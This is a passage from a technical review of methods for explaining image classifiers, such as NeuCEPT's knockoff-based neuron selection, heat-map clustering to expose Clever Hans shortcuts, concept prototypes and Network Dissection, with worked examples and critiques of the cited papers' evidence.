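Replacing C with the logit assumes that photos with different reasons for the label tend to have different logits. This works for A and B because shoals have the higher logit. In the earlier three-neuron example, however, both photos had a logit of 7 for different reasons. If every photo in a collection had a logit of 7, no neuron could carry any information about the logit, however much the reasons differed. Real logits vary, so the search will nearly always find neurons that account for differences in the logit. Whether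 those neurons also separate the reasons is an empirical question.

### The Markov blanket

Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large layers. Vu and colleagues approach the problem through the output's Markov blanket, by which they mean the smallest set of neurons in a layer such that, once their values are known, the rest of the layer adds no information about the output.

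Suppose the layer also has a neuron D, which is usually active when B is but has a weight of zero to the logit. D is correlated with the logit, but it doesn't help predict the logit once B is known. The blanket therefore includes B and leaves out D, whereas a ranking by plain correlation might well include both.

The layer-by-layer objective requires finding the blanket of the logit, then the blanket of that blanket, and so on. This gets harder with each step, because after the first step the target is a long list of activations instead of one number. A theorem lets Vu and colleagues skip this chain and search every layer directly for the blanket of the logit.

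The argument is short. Take a network with two layers before the logit.

1. The chain's set in the later layer determines the logit.
2. The chain's set in the earlier layer determines the activations of that later set.
3. So the earlier set also determines the logit.
4. The smallest earlier-layer set that determines the logit must then lie inside the chain's set, provided that there is only one smallest set.

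The direct search can therefore target fewer neurons than the chain, but all its targets are in the chain's set. For example, suppose the earlier layer has neurons p and q, the later layer has u = p + q and v = p − q, and the logit is u + v. The logit depends on both u and v, and determining both requires p and q, so the chain selects all four neurons. But q cancels out of the sum, leaving a logit of 2p, so the direct search targets only p in the earlier layer.

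The "precision guarantee" in the paper's title also comes from this. If 9 of the 10 neurons that a search returns belong to the logit's blanket, then at least 9 belong to the chain's larger set. The guarantee limits only wrong inclusions, so a search could miss most of the blanket without violating it.

The proviso in step 4 matters because if B had an exact copy, either of the two could serve in the blanket, and there would be two smallest sets. Vu and colleagues assume that the blanket is unique, as other researchers in the field do, and it usually is when no activation can be computed exactly from the others. But a trained layer can contain near-duplicates, and in a finite sample the choice between them may be close to arbitrary.

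### Knockoffs

Estimating a blanket from only a few hundred photos requires a statistical test, because with thousands of neurons, some irrelevant ones will track the logit by chance. NeuCEPT applies a method called Model-X knockoffs to neurons, taken from *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016). Geneticists have the same problem when they look for the few relevant variants among hundreds of thousands, and on Crohn's disease data the method yielded twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

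A knockoff is a fake neuron that serves as a control for a real one. The procedure goes as follows.

1. Generate a knockoff of every neuron's activations without looking at the logit. The knockoffs must relate to each other and to the real neurons so closely that swapping any neurons with their knockoffs would leave the joint distribution unchanged.
2. Score how important each neuron and each knockoff is for predicting the logit.
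3. Subtract the knockoff's score from the neuron's score, and call the result W.
4. Select the neurons whose W is above a threshold.

Shuffling a neuron's activations would produce an unfair control, though it is easier than making a proper knockoff. Neuron D is irrelevant but looks relevant because it is correlated with B. Shuffling would break that correlation, so the shuffled copy would score near zero and D would easily outscore it. A proper knockoff of D preserves the correlation with B, so D has no systematic advantage over it.

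For a neuron outside the blanket, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes. With a target q for the share of flukes, the threshold is the smallest t for which:

(1 + number of neurons with W ≤ −t) / (number of neurons with W ≥ t) ≤ q

If 30 neurons score above t and 2 score below −t, the ratio is (1 + 2)/30, or 0.1, which just meets a target of 10%. Keeping the ratio within the target controls the false discovery rate, which is the share of wrong selections averaged over imagined repetitions of the whole procedure, so any one list may have a larger share of wrong selections.

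Because of the 1 in the numerator, a list needs at least 10 neurons to pass at a 10% target. If a label depended on only three neurons, this version of the test would either return nothing or pad the list with irrelevant neurons. It is therefore not well suited to finding a handful of critical neurons, although a looser target would allow shorter lists.

The guarantee requires knowing the joint distribution of the activations. Candès and colleagues say that their method requires knowledge of the variables rather than the outcome, which makes sense when, for example, one has plenty of unlabelled data. Their preliminary experiments suggested that the method tolerates an estimated distribution. Anyone can get more data for this estimate by running more images through the neural network, but NeuCEPT uses only the images of one class, which are far fewer. ReLU activations are also exactly zero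 on many inputs, which a smooth bell curve cannot reproduce.

A more basic difficulty is that the logit is a weighted sum of all the activations in the penultimate layer. If every weight is nonzero and no activation can be computed from the others, then omitting any neuron leaves some uncertainty about the logit. The exact Markov blanket is then the entire layer, which in ResNet-50 is 2,048 neurons.

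In that situation the precision guarantee is true but uninformative, because every neuron belongs to the blanket and even a random list of neurons would have perfect precision. NeuCEPT's list is short because the test can only detect the stronger effects in a sample of that size, or because the researcher has imposed a limit. More photos would make the test more powerful and the list longer. The selected neurons seem better described as the ones with the most detectable effect on differences in the logit than as a set with a sharp natural boundary. They may still be very useful for finding reasons, though not because of the theorem.

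A later application of knockoffs has several of these problems. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied them to the features of a sparse autoencoder for a small language model, Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set. Enkhbayar claims the first use of knockoffs in this kind of research, but NeuCEPT had used them three years earlier. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features, ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through the model, and selected 129 features at a target of 10%.

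The outcome variable in this test was the human label of each sentence, positive or negative, not the language model's output. The 129 features carry information about sentiment, but the model may never use it, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that the association need not be causal. The knockoffs came from a Gaussian distribution, but one of the top features was active on only 5.2% of the inputs, and a Gaussian copy of it would almost never be exactly zero.

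Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow from controlling false discoveries, because a feature can fail the test if its effect is too small to detect in 4,096 sentences. The fivefold gap in W between selected and rejected features is also weak evidence, because Enkhbayar selected the features by their W.

### Planting a reason and looking for it

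After selecting the critical neurons, NeuCEPT clusters the inputs by their activations on those neurons. Each cluster is a candidate for one value of C. Checking a candidate requires knowing the network's true reasons, which nobody knows for an ordinary network.

Vu and colleagues deal with this by trying to build known reasons into a network. They first train it to recognise the ten handwritten digits in MNIST, then train it further to say only whether a digit is odd or even. If the second skill builds on the first, the network should label a 2 "even" because it is a 2, and a 4 "even" because it is a 4. Each label would then have five latent reasons, and the researchers would know which one applies to each image. In a second version, the network learns the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, and is then trained to distinguish only animals from objects. For comparison,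 they train ordinary networks on the two final labels from the start.

They score the clusters by cluster entropy, which is the entropy of the original digits within a cluster, averaged over the clusters. For the label "even", with five equally common digits, it works out like this:

| Contents of each cluster | Cluster entropy |
|---|---|
| one digit only | 0 bits |
| two digits in equal parts | 1 bit |
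| all five digits in equal parts | log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits |

At 0 bits the clusters match the planted reasons exactly, and at 2.32 bits they contain no trace of them. (For CIFAR-10 the upper extreme is about 2.58 bits for the six kinds of animal and 2 bits for the four kinds of object.)

Vu and colleagues report that NeuCEPT consistently detected the planted reasons on both datasets. They compare entropies across layers and between NeuCEPT and other ways of choosing neurons, including attribution scores. They show these entropies only as plots, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size. They also argue that highly attributed neurons do not necessarily identify mechanisms, which fits the example of A and B.

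The researcher chooses the number of clusters by hand, and this choice affects the score. With five digits, two clusters can't get below 1 bit, because at least one cluster has to mix several digits. Fifty clusters would tend to score better than five, simply because small groups are easier to keep pure. Five is a reasonable choice in the planted test, where the right answer is known. For the goldfish photos, nobody knows whether there should be two groups or seven, and a clustering program will return whatever number the researcher specifies.

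The comparison with ordinary networks is also less clear-cut than it looks, because a network trained only on the labels "animal" and "object" may still represent frogs and horses separately. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "cat and ship", and trained a ResNet-18 on only the merged labels. When training ended, the penultimate-layer activations formed five tight clusters, but the two original classes within each cluster were still separate.

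Yang and colleagues then split each merged label in two with a clustering program, trained a simple linear classifier on the reconstructed labels, and tested it on new photos. The classifier identified the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about the same as the network achieves when trained on all ten. The subclusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

So an ordinary network can keep its original classes apart without anyone planting them. This is unsurprising for "cat and ship", since it would be hard to recognise both from the same shapes. (Yang and colleagues merged two classes per label, and Vu and colleagues merged four to six, so the result may not fully carry over.) A low cluster entropy in an ordinary network therefore isn't necessarily a false alarm, and a low entropy in a pretrained network may have little to do with the planting. The evidence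 for a planted reason has to come from the difference in entropy between the two networks, which could be small even when the method works.

Pretraining may also add information that the network never uses for the final task. A network could encode which digit it was given and still classify the digit as odd or even in some other way. Vu and colleagues also ran tests in which they froze weights from the first stage of training. Freezing keeps the second stage from erasing what those weights encode, but it doesn't make the later layers use that information.

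NeuCEPT's selection step offers some protection, because a neuron with no effect on the logit doesn't belong in the blanket. The neurons u and v from the earlier example show why this protection is incomplete. Suppose p is 1 on every even digit, and q is 0 for a 2 and 1 for a 4.

| Digit | p | q | u = p + q | v = p − q | Logit, u + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

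If p varies slightly from image to image, the logit varies with it and depends on both u and v, so both belong in the blanket. Clustering on their activations would separate the 2s from the 4s perfectly, with an entropy of 0 bits. But the two clusters differ because of q, which has no effect on the logit. A network can therefore score perfectly on the planted test without using the planted distinction. Ruling this out would require changing q and checking whether the output changes.

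### Two groups of pneumonia predictions

Vu and colleagues also tried NeuCEPT on CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Nobody had planted reasons in this network. It predicted pneumonia for 2,978 images, and 60.6% of these predictions were right. After clustering, some groups had very different precision.

| Images with the prediction "pneumonia" | Number | Precision |
|---|---|---|
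| All | 2,978 | 60.6% |
| One group | 180 | 91.3% |
| Another group | 150 | 36.7% |

Chance does not plausibly explain gaps this large. If one drew 150 of these images at random, the precision would usually fall within about 8 percentage points of 60.6%. A doctor who knew that an X-ray belonged to the group of 150 would have good reason to distrust the prediction. Vu and colleagues then looked at the network's heat maps and found that the false positives were generally based on features outside the lungs.

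It is harder to tell whether the groups correspond to different reasons. NeuCEPT selects neurons for their information about the logit, so clusters based on those neurons may partly sort the images by logit. In most classifiers, predictions with higher logits are more often correct. A high-logit group and a low-logit group could therefore differ a lot in precision even if the network used the same features for both. Sorting the 2,978 images by logit and comparing precision at the top and bottom would show how much of the precision gap between the groups the logit accounts for.

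The heat maps are evidence of a real difference in reasons, since using features outside the lungs to predict "pneumonia" is different from using the lungs themselves. But the finding is about false positives in general. The evidence would be stronger if the correct predictions in the group of 150 also relied on features outside the lungs, because the group is supposed to share a reason, not just an error rate.

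The two groups also cover only 11% of the predictions. Based on the published figures, precision on the remaining 2,648 images is about 60%, almost the same as for all the predictions, so a doctor learns nothing new about those images from the two groups.

### A successor that selects differently

Thai, who co-wrote NeuCEPT, is also a senior author of *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). *NeurFlow* drops the statistical test and returns to a score that resembles contribution. It starts from the label's logit and selects the neurons in the layer below that matter most to it, then the neurons that matter most to each of those, and so on down.

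For each target neuron, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most. They score every neuron in the layer below by integrated gradients, which work like conductance but raise the layer's activations, instead of the photo, gradually from zero. They usually keep the 16 highest-scoring neurons. Because many single neurons are polysemantic, they then group neurons that respond to similar patches. They choose the number of clusters for a neuron's patches by silhouette score, which compares each patch's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. This removes one of the choices that NeuCEPT leaves to the researcher, although the clusters here contain patches instead of whole photos.

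In a ResNet-50, NeurFlow found separate groups of neurons for the label "bee" that responded to pink petals, to green backgrounds and to bees. Most photos the network wrongly labelled "bee" scored high on the petal and background groups. When Cao and colleagues switched off the neurons in the corresponding groups, the probabilities changed drastically and the network stopped predicting "bee". Switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

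Cao and colleagues also compared their neurons with NeuCEPT's. Switching off NeurFlow's groups changed the predicted probabilities more, with fewer neurons. But this test measures how much the label depends on the neurons, not how well they separate the reasons for it, so a method that selects neurons by contribution should do better. Neuron A would score far higher than neuron B, for example, because zeroing A removes most of the logit, while zeroing B removes at most half a point.

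The planted digits would be a more suitable test of which method better separates the reasons. One could run both methods on the same pretrained network, cluster the images by each method's neurons, and compare the cluster entropies, using the same numbers of neurons and clusters for both.

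## How are inputs grouped by the reason behind their label?

NeuCEPT groups inputs by the activations of a few selected neurons. One can also skip the selection, compute an explanation of every prediction, and put similar explanations together. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, did this with heat maps and called the method spectral relevance analysis. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up on signals that had nothing to do with it.)

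### Clustering heat maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues' main example was a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photos with labels such as "horse" and "car". The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type that isn't a neural network. They computed a heat map for every horse photo, shrank the maps to the same small size, and grouped them with spectral clustering.

Spectral clustering starts from a table S of the similarities between all pairs of maps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common version:

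similarity of maps i and j = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

L = I − D⁻¹S

Here σ sets how far apart two maps can be and still count as similar, I is the identity matrix, and D holds the row totals of S. The eigenvalues of L, a list of numbers that summarise the matrix, indicate how many groups there are. For example, four heat maps in two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within a pair and 0 between pairs, give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 1 and 1, with one zero for each separate group. If the similarity between the pairs rises to 0.1, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The large jump after the second value, known as an eigengap, still indicates two groups.

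The horse photos fell into four groups. The heat maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, wooden hurdles and other things found around horse riding in another, and a source tag in the remaining two. The tag appears in about a fifth of the horse photos. Cutting it out of a horse photo made the classifier's "horse" output much weaker, and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". A neural network with similarly high accuracy relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its output.

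Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag in individual heat maps, so clustering didn't discover it. Clustering was more useful on the neural network. This network needed square inputs, so the photos had padding along their borders. In photos of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Nobody noticed this when inspecting heat maps for all 20 labels by hand, but the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had large gaps, and one of the strategies behind them was using the padding. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

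The method is only partly automatic. According to a follow-up, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues read the cluster structure manually, although they write that the method summarised the horse strategies without any human interaction. A person also has to look at each group to see what its heat maps have in common.

### When the feature moves about the picture

One source tag produced two groups because some photos were portrait and others landscape. Presumably the tag's position or shape differed between the two formats once all the heat maps had the same dimensions.

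Pixel maps have this problem whenever a feature moves. Suppose a heat map has only two cells, left and right. A goldfish on the left gives (1, 0), a goldfish on the right gives (0, 1), and a water plant on the left gives (1, 0). The two goldfish maps are about 1.4 apart, but the maps for the left goldfish and the plant are identical, so a clustering program would group that goldfish with the plant.

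Shrinking the maps helps with small shifts but not with large ones. According to the preprint of the 2019 paper, each map is shrunk by adding up the relevance within each cell of a coarser grid, which preserves its location. That suits source tags and padding, which are nearly always in the same place, but not goldfish, whose position varies from image to image.

Delzer and Bender also point out that two features can occupy the same pixels. A background's texture and its colour cast cover the same region, so a heat map can't separate them. Relevances from a deeper layer may separate them, because different neurons there may respond to the two features. Adding up each neuron's relevance over all positions then removes information about location. With one neuron for goldfish and one for plants, the three photos above become (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the two goldfish photos are grouped together.

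### Relevance for each neuron

Layer-wise relevance propagation is a common way to get these numbers. It begins with the label's logit and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons in the layer below according to how much they contributed to it:

relevance of i = sum over j of (zᵢⱼ / sum over k of zₖⱼ) × relevance of j

Here j is a neuron in the upper layer, i and k are neurons in the lower one, and zᵢⱼ is the activation of i multiplied by its weight to j.

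In the penultimate layer, a neuron's relevance equals its contribution when the constant b is zero. The orange-scales neuron in the first goldfish example had an activation of 2 and a contribution of 4. If two neurons below it supplied 1.5 and 0.5 of that activation, they would receive three-quarters and one-quarter of its relevance, or 3 and 1. A neuron that feeds several others receives a share from each, and its relevance is the sum of those shares. If we ignore the constants, the relevances in every layer therefore add up to the same logit.

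The division can go wrong when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 10 and −9, their sum is 1, so a relevance of 1 in the upper layer becomes 10 and −9 in the lower one. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Dreyer and colleagues note that in networks with ReLU neurons this rule is very similar to multiplying activation by gradient. Another rule passes relevance only along positive contributions, which is less noisy but ignores the evidence against a label.

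Concept relevance propagation uses the same backward pass but lets relevance through only at neurons the researcher has chosen. The resulting heat map shows one neuron's part in the label. Delzer and Bender give the example of a network that detects smiles in photos with a watermark, which is usually bolder when the person is smiling. An ordinary heat map shows the mouth and the watermark together, while a restricted one can show either one separately.

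### A prototype for each reason

Dreyer and colleagues combine these pieces in a method they call Prototypical Concept-based Explanations. For every training photo with a given label, they compute each neuron's relevance in some layer, add it up over positions, and divide by the total size of all the relevances. Each photo becomes a list of shares. They then model the label's lists as a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped clouds:

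p(v) = λ₁ × N(v; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂ × N(v; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

In this formula, v is a photo's list of shares, λ is the weight of a cloud, μ is its centre, and Σ describes its width and which neurons' shares rise and fall together. Each centre is a prototype. Because a centre is only a list of numbers, Dreyer and colleagues show the training photo closest to it instead.

One average per label isn't enough, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose one neuron responds to feathers and the other to water. Half of the "flamingo" photos are close-ups, with shares near (0.8, 0.1), and the other half show flamingos standing in a lake, with shares near (0.4, 0.5). The remaining 0.1 goes to other neurons. The mean over all the photos is (0.6, 0.3), which describes none of them, but a single Gaussian would treat a photo there as the most typical flamingo.

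A mixture with two clouds avoids this. If each cloud has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both directions, the numbers are as follows.

| Photo | Feather and water shares | Density p | Log-likelihood, ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| typical close-up | (0.8, 0.1) | 7.96 | 2.1 |
| the joint mean | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.29 | −1.2 |
| mostly water | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.001 | −6.9 |

A photo counts as an outlier if its log-likelihood is far below the usual range for its label. Subtracting the nearest prototype shows what is unusual about it. For the last photo, the difference is (−0.3, +0.3), so the network relied less on feathers and more on water than usual. Someone still has to choose the threshold for outliers, and an unusual prediction can be correct.

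Estimating Σ takes many photos. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels, and eight prototypes would divide a label's 1,300 or so training photos into groups of about 160. A covariance matrix estimated from 160 points in 512 dimensions has no inverse, and the formula for N needs one. Software usually avoids this problem by adding a small constant to the variances. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are unstable when data is limited. The mixture still did somewhat better than k-means, a simpler method that uses only distances to the centres. In a test with known groups on ResNet-18, the mixture assigned 66.5% of photos to the right group, against 62.8% for k-means.

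### Relevance against activation

Dreyer and colleagues ran five tests of whether relevances make better prototypes than activations. These are the results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet photos, averaged over several layers. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Relevance (ε-rule) | Activation × gradient | Mean activation | Maximum activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 14.2 | 14.2 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
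| Stability | 90.6 | 90.7 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Sparseness | 36.6 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |
| Coverage | 66.5 | 66.3 | 41.6 | 39.5 |
| Outlier detection | 78.8 | 78.3 | 60.8 | 57.7 |

"Faithfulness" here measures how far the logit falls as neurons are zeroed in the order of importance given by the nearest prototype. Relevance has only a small advantage, which shrinks to 0.3 on VGG16 (12.2 against 11.9 for maximum activation).

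Stability is the similarity between prototypes from different subsets of the photos. Activation has the highest stability, but this may not mean its prototypes are better. Sparseness measures how far a prototype is from spreading its shares equally over all neurons, and a score of 4.9 means the prototype is almost flat. Any two nearly flat prototypes are similar, so they would score well on stability even if they carried no information about the photos.

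The gaps are much larger in the last two rows. For coverage, the researchers took eight related ImageNet labels, such as eight kinds of cat, fitted one prototype to each, and checked whether new photos were assigned to the right prototype. Guessing would score 12.5%. For outlier detection, they added photos from five more labels in the same family and measured how well the likelihood separated these from photos of the original eight. Guessing would score 50.

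Both tests use groups with different labels, but the method is meant to find different reasons for the same label. A relevance vector depends on which logit the backward pass starts from, so two photos with identical activations get different relevances if one pass starts from "lynx" and the other from "cougar". Part of relevance's advantage could therefore come from the label itself, and that part would disappear if every photo had the label "lynx". Some advantage would probably remain, since relevance filters out active neurons that don't affect the logit, but the table doesn't show how much.

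### Tigers, cats in cartons and blurred ties

The prototypes for single ImageNet labels give more direct evidence. Some exposed wrong labels in the training data. One prototype for "tiger cat" consisted of tigers, and "passenger car", which is meant for railway carriages, had prototypes for buses and cars. "Lacewing" included Leopard Lacewing butterflies, which are a different kind of insect. People had presumably collected these photos by searching for the label's name.

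Other prototypes suggested that the network uses shortcuts. A prototype for "white wolf" had high relevance on neurons that respond to fences, and one for "tennis ball" had high relevance on neurons for dogs. For "carton", the most characteristic feature was a grey watermark with Chinese characters across the whole image. Another cluster of "carton" photos showed cats sitting in cartons, and cat neurons had high relevance for the "carton" logit on these photos. The network gave them a high probability of "carton", but the carton alone might explain that. Removing the cats from the photos would test their effect more directly.

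The label "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, had a prototype with no helmet in it. Random cropping during training had removed the soldiers' heads from the images, and the network had learned to use their uniforms instead.

Dreyer and colleagues also used the likelihood to detect images unrelated to the training data. For networks that classify birds, the likelihood separated unrelated images from birds with an average score of 98.0, where 100 is perfect, compared with 92.0 for the network's own highest probability. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, an existing method based on the logits did slightly better. These tests show that relevances work well for detecting unfamiliar images, but they used only one prototype per label, so they are not evidence for dividing a label into several reasons.

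The likelihood did not flag one mistake, in which VGG16 labelled a blurred image from an unrelated collection "Windsor tie". Many of the training photos of ties have a low resolution, so relying on blur was normal for that label. The likelihood compares a prediction with the network's usual behaviour, so it can't detect mistakes which that behaviour causes.

### Grouping by the most important direction

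Fel and colleagues group photos by directions instead of single neurons. They put the penultimate-layer activations of one label's photos into a matrix A, with a row for each photo, and look for two smaller matrices without negative entries:

A ≈ U × Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction, and U contains the amount of each direction in each photo. Suppose three neurons have activations of 2, 1.5 and 1 on a lemon photo, and V has a "peel" direction of (2, 1, 0) and a "wedge" direction of (0, 1, 2). The photo is then 1 × peel + 0.5 × wedge. If the neurons' weights to "lemon" are 1, 1 and 0.5, one unit of peel adds 3 to the lemon logit and one unit of wedge adds 2. The photo has only half a unit of wedge, so its logit of 4 is made up of 3 from peel and 1 from wedge, and peel is its most important direction.

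Fel and colleagues chose this factorisation as a compromise. K-means clustering assigns each photo only one direction, so it can't represent a photo with both peel and a wedge. Principal component analysis allows mixtures but captures what varies between photos, so it may miss a dog's head that appears in every photo of a dog. It was also much less consistent when they repeated it on different subsets of the photos. But the non-negative factorisation had a relative reconstruction error of 0.57 on a ResNet-50, so its directions leave out much of what the layer contains.

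The grouping itself needs no clustering program, because each photo simply goes to its most important direction. Two measures then describe each group:

prevalence = photos in the group / all photos

reliability = correctly labelled photos in the group / photos in the group

In the lemon example, the 90% for peel was its prevalence, and the 40% for the pile of yellow objects was its reliability. Reporting the two separately is useful because a rare reason can cause many of the mistakes, while a common one can be quite safe. For "espresso", the most prevalent direction was the coffee in the cup, and other groups were for foam, latte art, transparent cups and the cup's handle.

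The strategy graph plots all the photos of a label. It places photos with similar lists of importances close together and colours each photo by its most important direction. The colours don't show near-ties, so a photo with importances of 3 for peel and 2.9 for wedge gets the same colour as one with 3 for peel and 0 for wedge, although the layout should still place them apart.

### Grouping by the whole activation profile

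Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, cluster activations without considering how they affect the label. For each input, they average each channel over the image, divide by the largest value the channel reaches on any input, and cluster the resulting profiles with HDBSCAN. This algorithm groups points in dense regions, so the researcher doesn't need to specify the number of groups.

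The division stops a neuron from dominating just because its activations are on a larger scale, but it also gives a neuron with no effect on the label as much weight as any other. Bäuerle and colleagues say their patterns are meant only to show how a layer responds to different inputs, not to explain predictions.

In the first layer of a small network for handwritten digits, the 1s fell into groups that leaned left, leaned right or stood upright. The layer responded differently to each group, but the network labels all of them "1", and later layers may well ignore the slant. In a late layer of a ResNet-50, by contrast, one group consisted of photos of people holding fish. Almost all the ImageNet training photos of tench show a person holding the fish, so it is worth testing whether the person affects the label.

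The groups also depend on how each channel is summarised. In an early layer of Inception-v3, using the maximum instead of the average grouped photos with an artificial white background with photos that merely had white regions. Using both the average and the spread separated them best.

### Prototypes for floods and cars

In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) extended Dreyer and colleagues' prototypes to networks that do more than label a whole picture. One network marked flooded areas in drone images, and the other drew boxes around cars. The backward pass started from a predicted flood area or box instead of a photo's label, but the rest of the method stayed much the same.

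The paper uses ten clusters for floods and four for cars. The flood prototypes included long, narrow floods, wide flooded plains and small floods in streets. The car prototypes were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. In one example, the network mistook a window in a roof for a white car. The prediction relied unusually heavily on a feature for the side windows of white vehicles, and the method flagged the prediction as an outlier. This is encouraging, but a single example doesn't show how many mistakes the method would catch or how many correct predictions it would wrongly flag.

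The colours may reflect the choice of layer more than the network's overall strategy. The car relevances came from the stem, at the beginning of the network, where neurons tend to respond to simple properties such as colours and edges. Prototypes from a later layer might divide the cars by shape or viewing angle.

The blurry cars made up 11% of the training examples, and their prototype had a cosine similarity of −0.98 to the average car, so it pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. Heydari and colleagues take this as a sign of poor data quality, but negative logits could also explain it. Relevance divides an output among neurons, so if the output is negative, every share changes sign. If the network was unsure about the blurry cars and their logits were below zero, their vectors would be reversed even if every neuron played the same part as in a clear photo. The group would then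 be a set of uncertain predictions that the network made in the same way as its predictions for clear photos.

### What a group of inputs can prove

A mixture with two clouds returns two prototypes whether or not there are two reasons. Suppose the water share in flamingo photos varied evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, with no gap. The program would still divide the photos, probably near 0.3, and put photos with shares of 0.29 and 0.31 in different groups. Density-based programs such as HDBSCAN can leave inputs ungrouped, and a missing eigengap is a warning that the groups may not be distinct, but neither shows definitively whether real data has distinct groups.

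The number of groups is also a choice. With one prototype for "fireboat", Dreyer and colleagues saw only boats spraying water. With more, they also saw boats that weren't spraying. The cats in cartons were outliers at first and got their own prototype only when the number increased. More prototypes also made the results less stable. Dreyer and colleagues leave choosing the number automatically to future work. HDBSCAN doesn't remove the problem, since Bäuerle and colleagues generally found more groups when they used more photos. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which repeats the source-tag analysis, says that some clustering choices are more informative than others, depending on the problem.

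Even clear, stable groups needn't involve different computations. The weights to a label are the same for every photo, so the label's score is always the same weighted sum over the penultimate layer, and two groups differ only in which terms are large. This difference is enough to support two latent reasons if the large terms stand for different features, such as fins and padding, but the case is weaker if they stand for the same bird seen from two distances.

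Researchers use several checks, and each leaves something open:

- Repeating the analysis on other subsets of the photos shows that a group isn't an accident of sampling. A division into portrait and landscape photos would pass easily.
- Comparing clusters of heat maps with clusters of the raw images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, helps to show whether the explanations add anything. In recordings of two Atari games, the heat maps separated phases of play that were harder to see in the game frames.
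- Asking people to name the groups tests whether each one has a recognisable theme. Eight machine-learning practitioners largely agreed on names for Bäuerle and colleagues' groups, but people can agree on a theme that the network doesn't use.
- Building a known shortcut into the data gives the analysis a right answer to find. Delzer and Bender show a case in which half of the handwritten 0s are red and all other digits are white. The 0s formed two distinct clusters, one that the network recognised by colour and one that it recognised by shape.

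Changing the feature and checking the output, as with the source tag and the padding, comes closest to showing whether the network relies on the feature.

The coloured 0s are an easy case, because the two groups are equally large and colour is a simple feature. Delzer and Bender also tried spectral relevance analysis where nearly all the photos of one label contained the shortcut. They wanted to use the clusters in place of the hand-made annotations that several methods for correcting shortcuts require. They report that the analysis worked poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance. This is a serious limitation, because a strong shortcut leaves few photos without it, and a correction method most needs to find those photos.

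## How is a selected neuron given a meaning?

Selecting neurons for the label "goldfish" might yield neurons 136, 812 and 1,406. These indices don't show whether a neuron responds to fins or to the rim of a glass bowl, so people need a description of each neuron to decide whether a reason is core or spurious. Each description is a hypothesis about which inputs activate the neuron and how strongly.

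### Looking at what activates the neuron

The simplest method is to run the network on a large collection of photos and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. Singla and Feizi's crowd workers looked at five such photos per neuron. But the top photos often have several things in common. Five photos of goldfish in bowls would fit "goldfish", "bowl" and "orange" equally well.

A heat map narrows this down by enlarging a channel's grid to the size of the photo and showing where the activation is high. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) highlights the positions where a channel's activation is in its top 1%. In one example, the highlighted region covered the heads of all the people in the photo. But a region can contain several features, as with the cougar behind wires.

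Another option is to alter an image until the neuron responds more strongly. Activation maximisation usually starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the activation. The result can be hard to interpret. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) compared their images with those of DiffExplainer, which uses gradients to adjust an image generator's prompt. DiffExplainer's images often produced higher activations, which they attribute to visual artefacts that don't depict anything recognisable. Starting from a real photo, as Singla and Feizi did, at least gives the viewer something familiar to compare the result with.

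### Overlap with labelled concepts

All of these methods rely on a person to name the neuron. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming with Broden, a collection of images with most pixels labelled by object, part, material or colour. The method treats each neuron as a detector for each of 1,197 concepts.

1. Find the threshold that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
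2. Mark the positions above the threshold as the neuron's active region.
3. Measure how well the active region overlaps with the pixels of each concept.
4. Name the neuron after the concept with the highest overlap, provided that the overlap is above 0.04.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Suppose a neuron's active region covers 60 pixels, the concept "fin" covers 50, and they share 30. The union is 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 pixels, so the IoU is 30/80, or 0.375. (The real calculation adds up the pixels over the whole collection before dividing.)

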